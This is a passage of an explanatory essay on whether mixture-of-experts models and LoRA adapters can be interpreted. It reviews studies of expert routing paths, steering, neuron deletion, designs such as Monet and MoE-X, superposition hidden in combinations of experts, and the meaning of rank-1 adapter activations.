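Even a perfectly labelled path would leave part of the computation unexplained. "Cholesterol" and "sugar" may share nine top-ranked experts, but the model has to continue the text differently after each word. The difference must come from attention, from the three other experts that gpt-oss-20b runs at each layer, or from how the shared experts respond to the blind part of each vector. If the neurons inside those experts are in superposition, knowing the path doesn't separate the features they represent.

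### Forcing tokens onto a path

Grouping tokens by path doesn't show that the path affects what the model writes, so Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, for example, they took the expert at each layer that the router most often ranked first for tokens such as "prayer" and "scripture". During generation, they added 8 to the router score of the path's expert in each of layers 16 to 31. The router still selected the other seven experts. As a control, they gave the same boost to one randomly chosen expert per layer.

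Each of these paths combines the experts that tokens used most often at each layer. The score for how consistently tokens used the same expert averaged 0.47 across layers for religion tokens and 0.19 for generic tokens. If 47% of tokens used the most common expert at each layer, independently of the other layers, only about six in a million would follow the whole 16-layer path. The path therefore represents a tendency that the tokens share, whereas Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that followed exactly the same sequence of experts.

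Forcing a path had its largest effect on the format of the output. Athmaram and colleagues forced colons in Python type annotations onto the path of colons in clock times, this time over layers 8 to 39. The untouched model normally continued with a type such as "int", and digits made up 8.7% of the characters, compared with 79.2% on the clock-time path. The paper's headline figure of a 44-fold increase uses random paths as the baseline, but these reduced the share of digits to 1.8%. Compared with the untouched model, the increase is about ninefold. The new path also conveyed less than a full clock-time format, since none of the four continuations they print, such as 188108824081, looks like a time of day.

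Concepts behaved differently. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese tokens and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religion words rose to 7.1 times its level on a random path, and the probability of a separate list of religion words, which weren't used to build the path, rose 12.4-fold. Because the path was built from Chinese text, the model can't simply have repeated the tokens used to build it. But the probability of the first set of words only rose from about 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed. A money path raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but it didn't make them more common in the generated text and had no effect on the separate word list.

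Athmaram and colleagues suspected that formats appear in the text because they reinforce themselves, with each digit the model writes making another digit more likely. They tested this by forcing the clock-time path on only some of the generated tokens.

| Tokens forced onto the clock-time path | Digits in the output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.5% |
| The first token | 21% |
| The first four | 60% |
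| All except the first four | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Pushing on four tokens was enough to start a run of digits that continued after the push stopped. The explanation for concepts, that religious words do not make further religious words more likely in this way, is still a hypothesis.

Athmaram and colleagues could not reliably steer six of the nine concepts they tried: medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time. Religion and money worked best, and law had a weak effect. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their vectors explained why some concepts responded better than others. Some paths also promoted the wrong concept. Forcing the nature path lowered the log-odds of nature words by 0.40 and raised those of religion words by 1.67. If a path reliably labelled one function, forcing it should favour that function over others.

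The size of the boost also makes the results harder to interpret. The top-ranked expert normally receives a weight of about 0.42 in the layer's output. The boost raises this to 0.96, which leaves 4% for the other seven experts combined, so the intervention removes most of their contribution as well as choosing an expert. Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion test at lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion path still raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times the normal level, although the result on the separate word list was not statistically significant. The effect disappeared at an equal share of one eighth. Random experts and experts that matched the religion experts in frequency of use or size of output did not have this effect at any weight. The choice of expert therefore matters, but forcing a token onto a path overstates how much that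 expert would do if the other seven had their normal weights.

Within Qwen3, the effect came from many layers together. Boosting only the few experts that Chinese and English religion words share raised the probability by a factor of 2 to 4, compared with 17 to 28 for all the middle layers. Removing a single expert on the path at one layer caused no reliable loss specific to the concept. This is consistent with a function spread over several experts, but also with a path that the model doesn't depend on. Removing whole paths would distinguish the two, but Athmaram and colleagues have not done this.

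The results in other models were weaker. The religion path had a 3.2-fold effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, a 1.3-fold effect in OLMoE and none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that steering works where each concept has its own path, but their figures for these three models don't fit this explanation. All six of the concepts they checked had separate paths in OLMoE, yet steering had a weaker effect there than in Qwen1.5-MoE, where only three did.

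### Neurons that follow a subject across experts

A path follows whole experts. Zhou and colleagues instead ranked individual neurons across all the experts in a layer. Over a sample of text, a neuron's importance is

I = √(Σ (p·a)²) · ‖w‖

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the weight that the router gives its expert, and w is the direction that the neuron writes to the residual stream. The sum runs over all tokens, and p is zero when the router doesn't select the expert. They used nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, each in free-form and multiple-choice versions, and free-form code. The sets of top-ranked neurons overlapped far more for two samples of the same kind than for samples of different kinds.

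Some of that overlap could arise just because the router sends similar text to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much by fixing the number of neurons selected in each expert and assuming those neurons were drawn at random. They also calculated how many selected neurons two kinds of text would share if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for both.

| Overlap between two sets of top-ranked neurons | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
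| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if neurons were drawn from the whole layer at random | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Expected for the same kind of text, from the numbers per expert | 37.7% | 17.7% |
| Observed for the same kind of text | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Observed for different kinds of text | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| Expected for different kinds, with a fixed order in each expert | 28.9% | 48.5% |

The first three rows roughly measure how informative the boundaries between experts are. In Qwen3, the number of important neurons in each expert accounts for just over half of the overlap beyond chance. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 wider experts per layer, it accounts for about a fifth. The rest depends on which neurons are important inside each expert.

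The last two rows help show whether a mixed expert uses the same neurons for its different jobs. If it did, the observed overlap between different kinds of text would be close to the figure in the bottom row. In all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the overlap is well below that figure, though still higher than random selection within experts would give. So mixed experts use partly separate neurons for different jobs. This weakens the argument that routers mix subjects so that the subjects can share neurons, but doesn't refute it, because the texts differ in broad subject and the argument concerns much finer categories. Important neurons could also still respond to many features within one subject.

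Vocabulary explains little of the difference between subjects. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every sample, the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap kept 74–91% of its size. How often the router uses each expert explains more. When they corrected each neuron's score for the number of tokens its expert had processed, same-kind overlap in Qwen3 fell from 66% to 49% and different-kind overlap rose from 16% to 21%.

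The format of the text also matters, though less than its subject. Averaged over several set sizes, the neuron sets for free-form and multiple-choice text on the same subject overlapped by 35%, compared with 61% for two free-form samples and 67% for two multiple-choice samples on the same subject. When the subject changed but the format stayed the same, the overlap was lower still, at about 15% for free-form text and 21% for multiple-choice questions. A set of neurons that appears specific to mathematics is therefore partly specific to how the mathematics is presented, and labels based on subject would miss this.

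The importance of neurons can also change while routing stays nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through pre-training and selected 240 cases in which the ranking of neurons changed noticeably between consecutive checkpoints but at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts. On fresh text, 209 of the 240 again showed a noticeable change in ranking with little change in routing. Tracking only which experts ran would have missed most of what changed in these layers.

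### How far an expert's border helps

Zhou and colleagues next looked at neurons that ranked highly for only one of the nine kinds of text. These exclusive neurons made up 28–40% of each set. An expert counts as enriched for mathematics, for example, if mathematics accounts for a larger share of the exclusive neurons in that expert than in the whole layer, and the difference is greater than chance would explain. If mathematics accounts for 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons and 40% of the expert's, the enrichment is fourfold.

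For a typical kind of text, 13–23% of experts were enriched, and they contained 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to that kind. If each expert served exactly one of the nine kinds, 11% of experts would be enriched for each kind and would contain all of its exclusive neurons. The observed figures imply that the average expert is enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 kinds. At this coarse level, experts are far from thoroughly mixed, even though they process all the subjects to some extent.

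The router follows this pattern on new text. In Qwen3, the enriched experts received 40% of the expert selections for their own kind of text and 14% for the others. An analyst interested in code could therefore start with about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer and expect to find most of the neurons that matter only for code. But for a typical kind of text, about 60% of the selections go to experts outside the enriched group, and most of the important neurons also matter for at least one other kind.

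To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Zhou and colleagues deleted the top 10% for one kind of text at a time. Deleting the code set reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models. Deleting either mathematics set reduced scores on grade-school mathematics problems to about 1% or less. Deleting a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points, so the damage came from the choice of neurons rather than the number deleted.

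This shows that the neurons are necessary for the tasks, but they may be necessary for other tasks too. Zhou and colleagues tested each deletion only on matching tasks, and they also deleted neurons that are important for several subjects. If some of these neurons are needed to write any coherent text, deleting them would ruin performance on every subject, including programming. Deleting only the neurons that are important for a single subject, and testing the model on all subjects, would show how specialized those neurons are.

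Spreading a function over several experts makes a model harder to interpret even without superposition. If every neuron in Qwen3 had a single meaning, an analyst who wanted to explain how the model writes code would still have to collect the relevant neurons from many experts in each of 48 layers and work out how they combine. But an expert that does several jobs is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears, because the jobs may use partly different neurons, and the other experts that process a token may show which job the expert is doing.

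## Models built so that each expert holds one feature

The counting step of the objection depends on a layer having far fewer experts than features. Several groups have therefore trained language models whose experts are so numerous, or so small, that each might hold a single feature. Herbst and colleagues found that, among ordinary MoE models, labels fit experts better when routing was sparser, and these designs make routing much sparser still.

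### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Memory limits how many experts a layer can have. An earlier design, PEER (Parameter Efficient Expert Retrieval), gives each expert a single neuron, but a million such experts still need 4.3 billion parameters per layer if the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by storing half-experts and combining them.

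In one version of their model, Monet, a layer stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves. Bottom half i is a matrix Uᵢ that turns the token's vector x into a few neuron activations, and top half j is a matrix Vⱼ that projects those activations back to the residual stream. Leaving out bias terms, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx)

where σ is the nonlinear function. Any bottom can go with any top, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Doubling the number of halves quadruples the number of experts, so the parameters grow only with the square root of the expert count. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons. Storing all the experts separately would take about 17 billion parameters per layer, while the halves take about 34 million. A second version cuts each expert into left and right halves, with the same saving.

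One router selects bottom halves and another selects top halves. The weight of expert (i, j) is the product gᵢgⱼ of the two scores, so the output of one such pair of routers is

y = Σⱼ gⱼVⱼ (Σᵢ gᵢσ(Uᵢx))

This formula shows how the saving makes the layer harder to analyze. The layer has 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, the usual number for a dense layer of this width, and each neuron belongs to 512 experts. Monet increases the number of experts without adding neurons, so the ratio of features to neurons stays the same. The inner sum also combines the activations of all the selected bottom halves into one list of 16 numbers, which becomes the input to the top halves. If bottoms 3 and 9 both run, the activations of their fifth neurons are added together, and the top halves receive only the total.

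The experts can't run independently either. If the routers select bottoms 3 and 9 and tops 20 and 41, all four combinations run, even if the token needs only two. Monet reduces this problem by using several pairs of routers.

### What Monet's experts respond to

Park and colleagues illustrate the experts with the tokens that received the highest routing scores. One expert responds to names of US states, and another to "Maxwell" and "Einstein" in texts about electromagnetism. In a version trained on code, one expert responds to strings in several programming languages.

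Some of the examples fit their labels less well. Park and colleagues label expert 48,936 "Bay Areas" and contrast it with an expert for "Bayesian" to show that experts separate two meanings of the same letters. But seven of the ten strongest tokens for the "Bay Areas" expert are "Water", in names such as the San Diego County Water Authority, and only three are "Bay". The expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responds to SO₂ and CCl₄ but also to a product called "Formula F2", so "letters in formulas and codes" would describe it about as well.

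Park and colleagues also had a chat version of the model describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the model described a thin, protective membrane that surrounds living tissue. They acknowledge that they show these descriptions only as examples and that measuring their quality is an open question. They don't report what share of the 262,144 experts has a single clear meaning.

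### Removing experts by subject and language

The quantitative evidence comes from deleting experts. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any of the other 13. They then deleted the experts for one subject at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers all 14 subjects.

Across the 14 deletions, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points on the targeted subject and 0.2 points on each other subject. Chemistry lost the most, at 5.5 points, and law lost only 0.8. The deletions were clearly selective, but much of the targeted knowledge survived. Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter models score 34–35% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so the average drop on a targeted subject was between a quarter and a third of the models' margin over guessing.

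The experts separated programming languages better. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems that the code model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points for Python, and removing the JavaScript experts lowered it by 9.1 points for JavaScript. For the other languages, the share fell by between 0.6 and 1.8 points on average.

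Toxic language was harder to remove. Deleting the 4.1% of experts whose routing scores correlated most with toxic text lowered the probability that the model would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% of the experts lowered that probability to 56% but also lowered the benchmark scores by about one point.

These experiments are good evidence that Monet sorts its experts by subject more than an ordinary MoE model does. In OLMoE, no expert met the twofold criterion for any subject. The experiments are much weaker evidence that each expert holds one feature. Park and colleagues deleted each subject's experts as a group, and the average group contained 2.2% of Monet's experts, or about 5,800 per layer. Each expert in the biology group could mix a hundred features of biology without changing the result. Since an average of 2.2%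 of the experts met the criterion for each of the 14 subjects, about 69% met it for none.

Monet performs slightly worse than dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In tests without worked examples in the prompt, the left-and-right version scored 0.6 to 1.0 points lower on the average of eight benchmarks, and the bottom-and-top version scored 1.7 to 2.1 points lower, although both had 8–10% more parameters. Monet also loses the usual saving in computation because, to run efficiently on current hardware, it computes every half-expert for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero.

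### MoE-X: few neurons active at a time

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) try to make individual neurons easier to interpret instead of using more experts. Their model, MoE-X, has only eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token.

The design of MoE-X is based on the fact that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is equivalent to one very wide layer. If z lists the activations of every expert's neurons, each multiplied by the router's weight for that expert, the output is a single matrix times z. Most of z is zero because most experts don't run. But in the experts that do run, nearly all neurons are active, because GELU, the nonlinear function in many language models, almost never outputs exactly zero. MoE-X instead uses ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input.

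MoE-X also replaces the usual router with a rule that favours whichever experts would have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the rule estimates the number:

1. For each input dimension i, take the mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ of the expert's weights on that dimension.
2. For a token x, compute μ = Σ mᵢxᵢ and s² = Σ vᵢxᵢ². If the weights followed a normal distribution, these would be the mean and variance of a neuron's input.
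3. Estimate the number of active neurons as D·Φ(μ/s), where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Run the two experts with the lowest estimates.

With 2,048 neurons per expert, a μ/s ratio of −1.0 predicts about 325 active neurons, and a ratio of −1.4 predicts about 165. The correlation between the estimates and the true counts was above 0.95. Training also adjusts the experts through this rule, which pushes them to be sparser. About 313 neurons were active per token with ReLU and an ordinary router, compared with about 166 with the new rule.

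### The chess test

To measure interpretability, Yang and colleagues trained small models on the written moves of chess games. A model that predicts the next move well has to track the board, and the researchers know the true board after every move. They looked for 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Their coverage score takes the neuron that best detects each property and averages those neurons' F1 scores. Their reconstruction score uses only neurons with a precision of at least 0.95 and measures how well they recover the whole board together.

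| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |

MoE-X has the highest scores, but much of its lead depends on starting every expert from a trained dense layer. When it started from random weights, it scored about the same as a dense model that had trained for longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, since each expert processes only a quarter of the tokens. Starting from a trained layer makes up for that. The new routing rule contributed little, raising the reconstruction score from 0.829 to 0.840 once the experts used ReLU.

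As with the probes of trained experts, taking the best detector favours models with more neurons. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in the layer and the dense model has 4,096. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues widened a dense model to 8,192 neurons and its coverage reached 0.53, higher than any score in the table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but this suggests that extra neurons can produce much of the gain in coverage without experts.

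On the chess interpretability test, Monet and PEER, the designs with the most experts, scored below the plain dense model, although they predicted moves about as well. Yang and colleagues suspect that selecting experts by pairs lowered the scores because it prevents the experts from acting independently. Monet may have scored low simply because the test measures neurons, weighted by the router, whereas Park and colleagues make their claim about experts. If each neuron serves 512 experts, a neuron could mix many features even if the combined experts did not. The result is therefore evidence against single-meaning neurons in Monet, but it does not settle whether its experts have single meanings.

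Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary text. A language model described each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, then predicted which passages would activate it. The test passages came from all levels of activation, not only the highest, which avoids the main weakness of most expert labels. The small MoE-X did about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the medium MoE-X did better. The SAE came from a smaller model than the medium MoE-X, so size may explain part of that improvement.

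MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and about as well as an ordinary MoE model. On web text, its small version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 and 18.4 for an ordinary MoE model. Its medium version had a perplexity of 14.8, compared with 17.2 for GPT-2 and 15.4 for the ordinary MoE model. The comparison with GPT-2 favors the MoE models, which used about 50% more parameters per token. Running GPT-2 small through the SAE raised its perplexity to 31.6. MoE-X avoids this increase because it needs no SAE.

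### Experts with a single direction

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 8,192 experts, 1,024 in each of eight layers. Each expert has one neuron, which is about as small as an expert can be. It reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction back. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in angle to each token.

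The abstract calls such experts "monosemantic by construction", but the paper's own inspection contradicts this. The researchers projected each expert's output direction onto the vocabulary and listed the ten words it most promotes. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists, such as one that promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Another 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, 12% collected common tokens and formatting debris, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. An expert with a single output direction can still represent several features because training can make them share that direction, as Bricken and colleagues explained with their one-neuron network.

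The specialists influence the output. Shifting a token's position in the router's space towards a temporal expert raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, and rewriting its output direction lowered it by 46%, with no change on control prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because at most a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer run for a token, so a random one would usually have been idle. Blocking another active expert would be a fairer comparison.

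Steering two experts together worked only when they were in different layers. Steering towards the temporal expert alone increased temporal words by 567% on one prompt set. Adding a geographic expert in the same layer cut that increase to 41%, while adding a number expert in another layer reduced it only to 513%. The paper attributes the interference within a layer to the steering method, which disturbs the selection of every expert in that layer. Testing combinations within a layer would therefore require a different method.

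### Experts with a private output

In an ordinary MoE layer, all the selected experts write to the same dimensions of the residual stream, so their outputs overlap even if each expert holds only one feature. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) removes this overlap. Its model has 768 experts per layer and a 768-dimensional stream, and each expert writes to one dimension that no other expert in the layer can write to. Each expert has eight neurons, and 38 experts run for each token.

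They tested whether people could read these output dimensions by having a language model describe each one from the passages where it was most active. The model then scored the description on new passages, giving r, and scored a description borrowed from another dimension on the same passages, giving q. Specificity is

(r − q) / (1 − q)

which is 0 if the borrowed description fits equally well and 1 if the dimension's own description fits perfectly.

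| What the description covers | Own description, r | Borrowed description, q | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions of a dense model | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dimensions of an ordinary MoE model | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Dimensions with private experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| SAE latents, dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| SAE latents, private experts | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

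The descriptions fit their own dimensions about equally well in every row. Those for the private outputs fit other dimensions worse than in the other rows, so the private dimensions differ more from one another. Even for the strongest passages, a fit of 0.6 is far from perfect, so most dimensions probably don't have a single meaning.

The ordinary MoE model in this comparison also had 768 tiny experts, but its output dimensions were no more readable than random directions. Having many small experts was therefore not enough to make the outputs readable. However, the test is a poor fit for this model because each output dimension is a sum over 38 experts. Describing each expert's contribution separately would show whether the experts themselves were less specific.

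The private outputs make prediction noticeably worse. The ordinary MoE model reached a loss of 2.22 (a perplexity of about 9.2), compared with 2.42 (11.2) for the model with private outputs and 2.45 (11.6) for a dense one. The ordinary model also had a third more parameters, which may explain some of the gap. The guarantee applies to one layer at a time, since attention and later layers can mix the dimensions again.

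### Small models so far

Monet's largest model has 4.1 billion parameters, less than a seventh of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The others are smaller. MoE-X uses at most 555 million parameters per token, and the model with private outputs has 274 million in total. The model with single-direction experts has 76 to 84 million and was trained only on Wikipedia articles. According to its paper, the reported effects may change at a billion parameters.

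*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that builds on PEER and Monet. Its author trained models of under a billion parameters, for less than a day each, on one or two graphics processors. Groups of experts specialized in code, biomedical text or academic citations without supervision. But the author calls "Interpretable by construction" a guiding vision, "not a property I've demonstrated", and adds that knowing which inputs activate an expert is not the same as knowing what it computes.

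### Meanings in combinations of experts

The report's model can run up to 12 experts per layer for each token. A commenter pointed out that experts which run together can hide superposition in their combinations, and gave this example:

| Concept | Activation of expert 1 | Activation of expert 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 10 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Bird | 10 | 10 |

Two experts represent three concepts, and later layers can recover all three. If e₁ and e₂ are the experts' activations, a neuron that computes ReLU(e₁ − e₂) responds only to dogs, one that computes ReLU(e₂ − e₁) responds only to cats, and one that computes ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 10) responds only to birds.

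An analyst could easily miss this. If dogs are much more common than birds in the text, most examples for expert 1 will be about dogs, and "dogs" will look like a good label. Deleting expert 1 then removes the dog pattern, as the analyst would expect, but it also changes the bird pattern from (10, 10) to (0, 10), which later layers process as a cat.

This is the original superposition problem with experts in place of neurons. The directions for dog, cat and bird share a two-dimensional space, with the bird direction at 45 degrees to each of the other two. The arrangement fails when a dog and a cat appear together, because their directions add up to the bird direction. Training should therefore favour this arrangement for concepts that rarely occur together, as in the toy models.

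Adding experts doesn't prevent a model from representing features with combinations of experts. A layer that runs 4 of its 1,024 experts at a time has about 45 billion possible combinations, and adding experts increases that number. Running only one expert at a time would rule out combinations within the layer, but several features could still share that expert.

The commenter blamed the usual training loss, arguing that a model can always predict text a little better by packing more features into particular combinations. The commenter suggested training the experts to match a fixed target, such as the predictions of a larger model, so that there is less to gain from further packing, but gave no experimental results.

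### Testing for hidden combinations

In reply, the author proposed checking pairs of experts that often run together. The author reasoned that if each expert has its own meaning, the two should run together about as often as they would if they were independent, which is the product of their individual activation rates.

Suppose 1% of tokens are about dogs, 1% about cats and 1% about birds, with no overlap. Expert 1 runs on the 2% of tokens about dogs or birds, and expert 2 runs on the 2% about cats or birds. If the two experts ran independently, they would run together on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of tokens. Instead, they run together on the 1% about birds, which is 25 times as often.

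The test would flag this pair, but it would also flag many pairs whose features just occur together in text. An expert for anatomy and an expert for disease could each run on 2% of tokens and coincide on 1% because medical texts mention both. Features of language are rarely independent, so a high joint rate can only identify pairs worth examining. The next step would be to read the passages where both experts run. The separate labels explain the combination if experts labeled "anatomy" and "disease" both run on passages about diseased organs, but not if experts labeled "dogs" and "cats" both run on passages about birds.

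Monet would need an adapted version of the independence test. Its routers select halves of experts, so selecting experts (3, 20) and (9, 41) also selects (3, 41) and (9, 20). Whole experts would therefore fail the test regardless of their meaning. Testing the halves would avoid this problem, but Park and colleagues claim that whole experts, not halves, have single meanings.

The status report lists the test as future work, and the papers on Monet, MoE-X, single-direction experts and private outputs do not report it either. The nearest evidence comes from the SAE that Mankash and colleagues trained on the private outputs. It rewrote the 768 dimensions of each layer as 12,288 latents, and a sample of those latents was at least as specific as the dimensions. The SAE's only input is those 768 numbers, so any distinction beyond the sign and strength of one dimension must come from a combination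 of dimensions. Many of these combinations may be as harmless as that of anatomy and disease. Comparing each latent's description with the descriptions of the dimensions it combines would show how many are not.

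## Adapters: small modules that still mix features

LoRA adapters are small and separate from the rest of the model, but that isn't enough to make them readable. A rank-16 adapter changes what a weight matrix does through only 16 numbers per token, and engineers can remove it without touching the rest of the model. In an ordinary adapter, however, those 16 numbers have no fixed meanings, so there is no definite answer to whether any one of them is monosemantic.

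### Inner numbers without fixed meanings

An adapter adds Bz to the output of a weight matrix, where z = Ax is its short inner vector. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

An adapter with the matrices BM⁻¹ and MA therefore changes the model exactly as the original does, but its inner vector is Mz instead of z.

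Take an adapter of rank 2 whose inner vector is (s, h), where s is the strength of mathematical symbols and h is the strength of hesitation, such as "Hmm". If b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B, the adapter adds sb₁ + hb₂. Now choose

M = [1 1; 0 1] and M⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. The inner vector becomes (s + h, h), and the columns of BM⁻¹ are b₁ and b₂ − b₁. The adapter now adds

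(s + h)b₁ + h(b₂ − b₁) = sb₁ + hb₂,

which is the same as before. For a token with s = 3 and h = 2, the inner vector is (3, 2) in one version and (5, 2) in the other. Both numbers are monosemantic in the first version, while the second has one that mixes symbols with hesitation. No experiment on the model's behaviour could show which version is right.

Neurons don't have this freedom, because a layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A plain adapter applies no such function between A and B. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) explains that most optimizers treat equivalent pairs of matrices differently, so the pair that training produces depends partly on the starting values and the optimizer.

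One remedy is to describe the product BA instead of A and B separately. *W2T* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition, which writes BA as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and gives the same result for every equivalent pair. The description is then consistent but not necessarily meaningful, because the decomposition makes the directions uᵢ orthogonal to each other, and likewise the vᵢ, while features in superposition overlap. If b₁ and b₂ overlapped in the example above, the singular directions would again mix symbols with hesitation.

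### One direction per matrix

At rank 1, M is a single non-zero number, so it can change only the scale and sign of the adapter's one read direction a and one write direction b. The adapter adds (a·x)b.

The drawback is that everything the adapter learns at that matrix has to pass through the one number a·x. If the token's vector is a sum of features, x = Σ xᵢWᵢ, then

a·x = Σ xᵢ(a·Wᵢ),

so every feature whose direction overlaps with a contributes. The toy networks used a ReLU to delete some of this interference, but a plain adapter has no such filter. It also responds to every contributing feature by adding some multiple of the same direction b.

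Whether a rank-1 adapter's activations mix features depends on how much training has to teach at the matrix it modifies, so Masiak and colleagues' conclusion that they are "polysemantic by construction" is a little too strong. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes rank-1 adapters that each modify a single matrix and contain one hidden behaviour. In 32 of them, a common word triggers a theme. These adapters fired on 97.7% of new prompts with the trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences, and the paper describes them as readable direction by direction. An adapter that learns one thing can therefore have one meaning, but most fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once.

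### 448 numbers from a reasoning model

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) studied such a case in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They added a rank-1 adapter to each of the three feed-forward and four attention matrices in every layer, for a total of 448 adapters. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model.

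The adapters recovered most of what full fine-tuning on the same data achieved.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

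The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the lowest recovery figure depends on a few problems. Still, it is clear enough that Ward and colleagues confined most of the improvement to 448 numbers per token.

To find out what these numbers respond to, they collected the 64 training contexts where each one was most active. A language model, gpt-5-mini, read the contexts, wrote an explanation of at most ten words, and classified the number as cleanly monosemantic, broad but consistent with every example, or polysemantic. For comparison, it did the same for the first 60 neurons in each feed-forward layer of the base model.

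The judge classed 22% of the adapter's numbers as cleanly monosemantic, and Ward and colleagues report that the neurons were monosemantic about as often. The adapter's numbers responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the language of reasoning. In two hand-picked examples, one number responds to the word "Wait" and another to the numbering of positions in molecules.

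So the separation did not produce cleaner units. Each adapter is as small as a LoRA adapter can be and reads only one thing, yet about 350 of the 448 numbers had no single clear meaning.

Ward and colleagues then treated the 448 numbers at each token as one vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, with eight times as many latents as inputs and about 16 active at a time. Roughly 2,000 latents remained after they removed the inactive ones. The same judge classed 62% of these as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. One latent activates on "is" when it defines a quantity, and another on the word "closed" in topology.

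The increase from 22% to 62% suggests that much of the mixing was superposition, which an SAE can undo. About 1,240 latents were clean. If even half of them are distinct features, the vector represents more features than it has dimensions (448), so some features must overlap. The count is only suggestive, because the SAE may have split single features into several latents.

The judging method makes the percentages uncertain. The same model wrote and graded each explanation from the same 64 contexts, without testing it on new text, and it was instructed that features "should be monosemantic". These biases affect neurons, adapter numbers and latents alike, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage. But rare latents may have an advantage. For example, the strongest contexts for a latent that responds to the formula for the volume of a sphere could come from only a few solutions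 and so look alike.

A useful control would replace the 448 learned read directions with random ones and train the same SAE on the resulting activations. Random projections can preserve sparse features well enough for an SAE to recover some of them. If its latents were as clean as those from the learned directions, the SAE would mostly be finding features of the base model's activations, whether or not the adapter used them.

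The labels also describe only when a number is active, not what its adapter does to the output. Ward and colleagues tried to find out what the adapters do by steering the model along individual directions. They needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see an effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait", so they call the results inconclusive. Removing adapters gave clearer results. When the attention adapters were removed, the model still outperformed the base model. Without its feed-forward adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one.

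### A smaller thing to take apart

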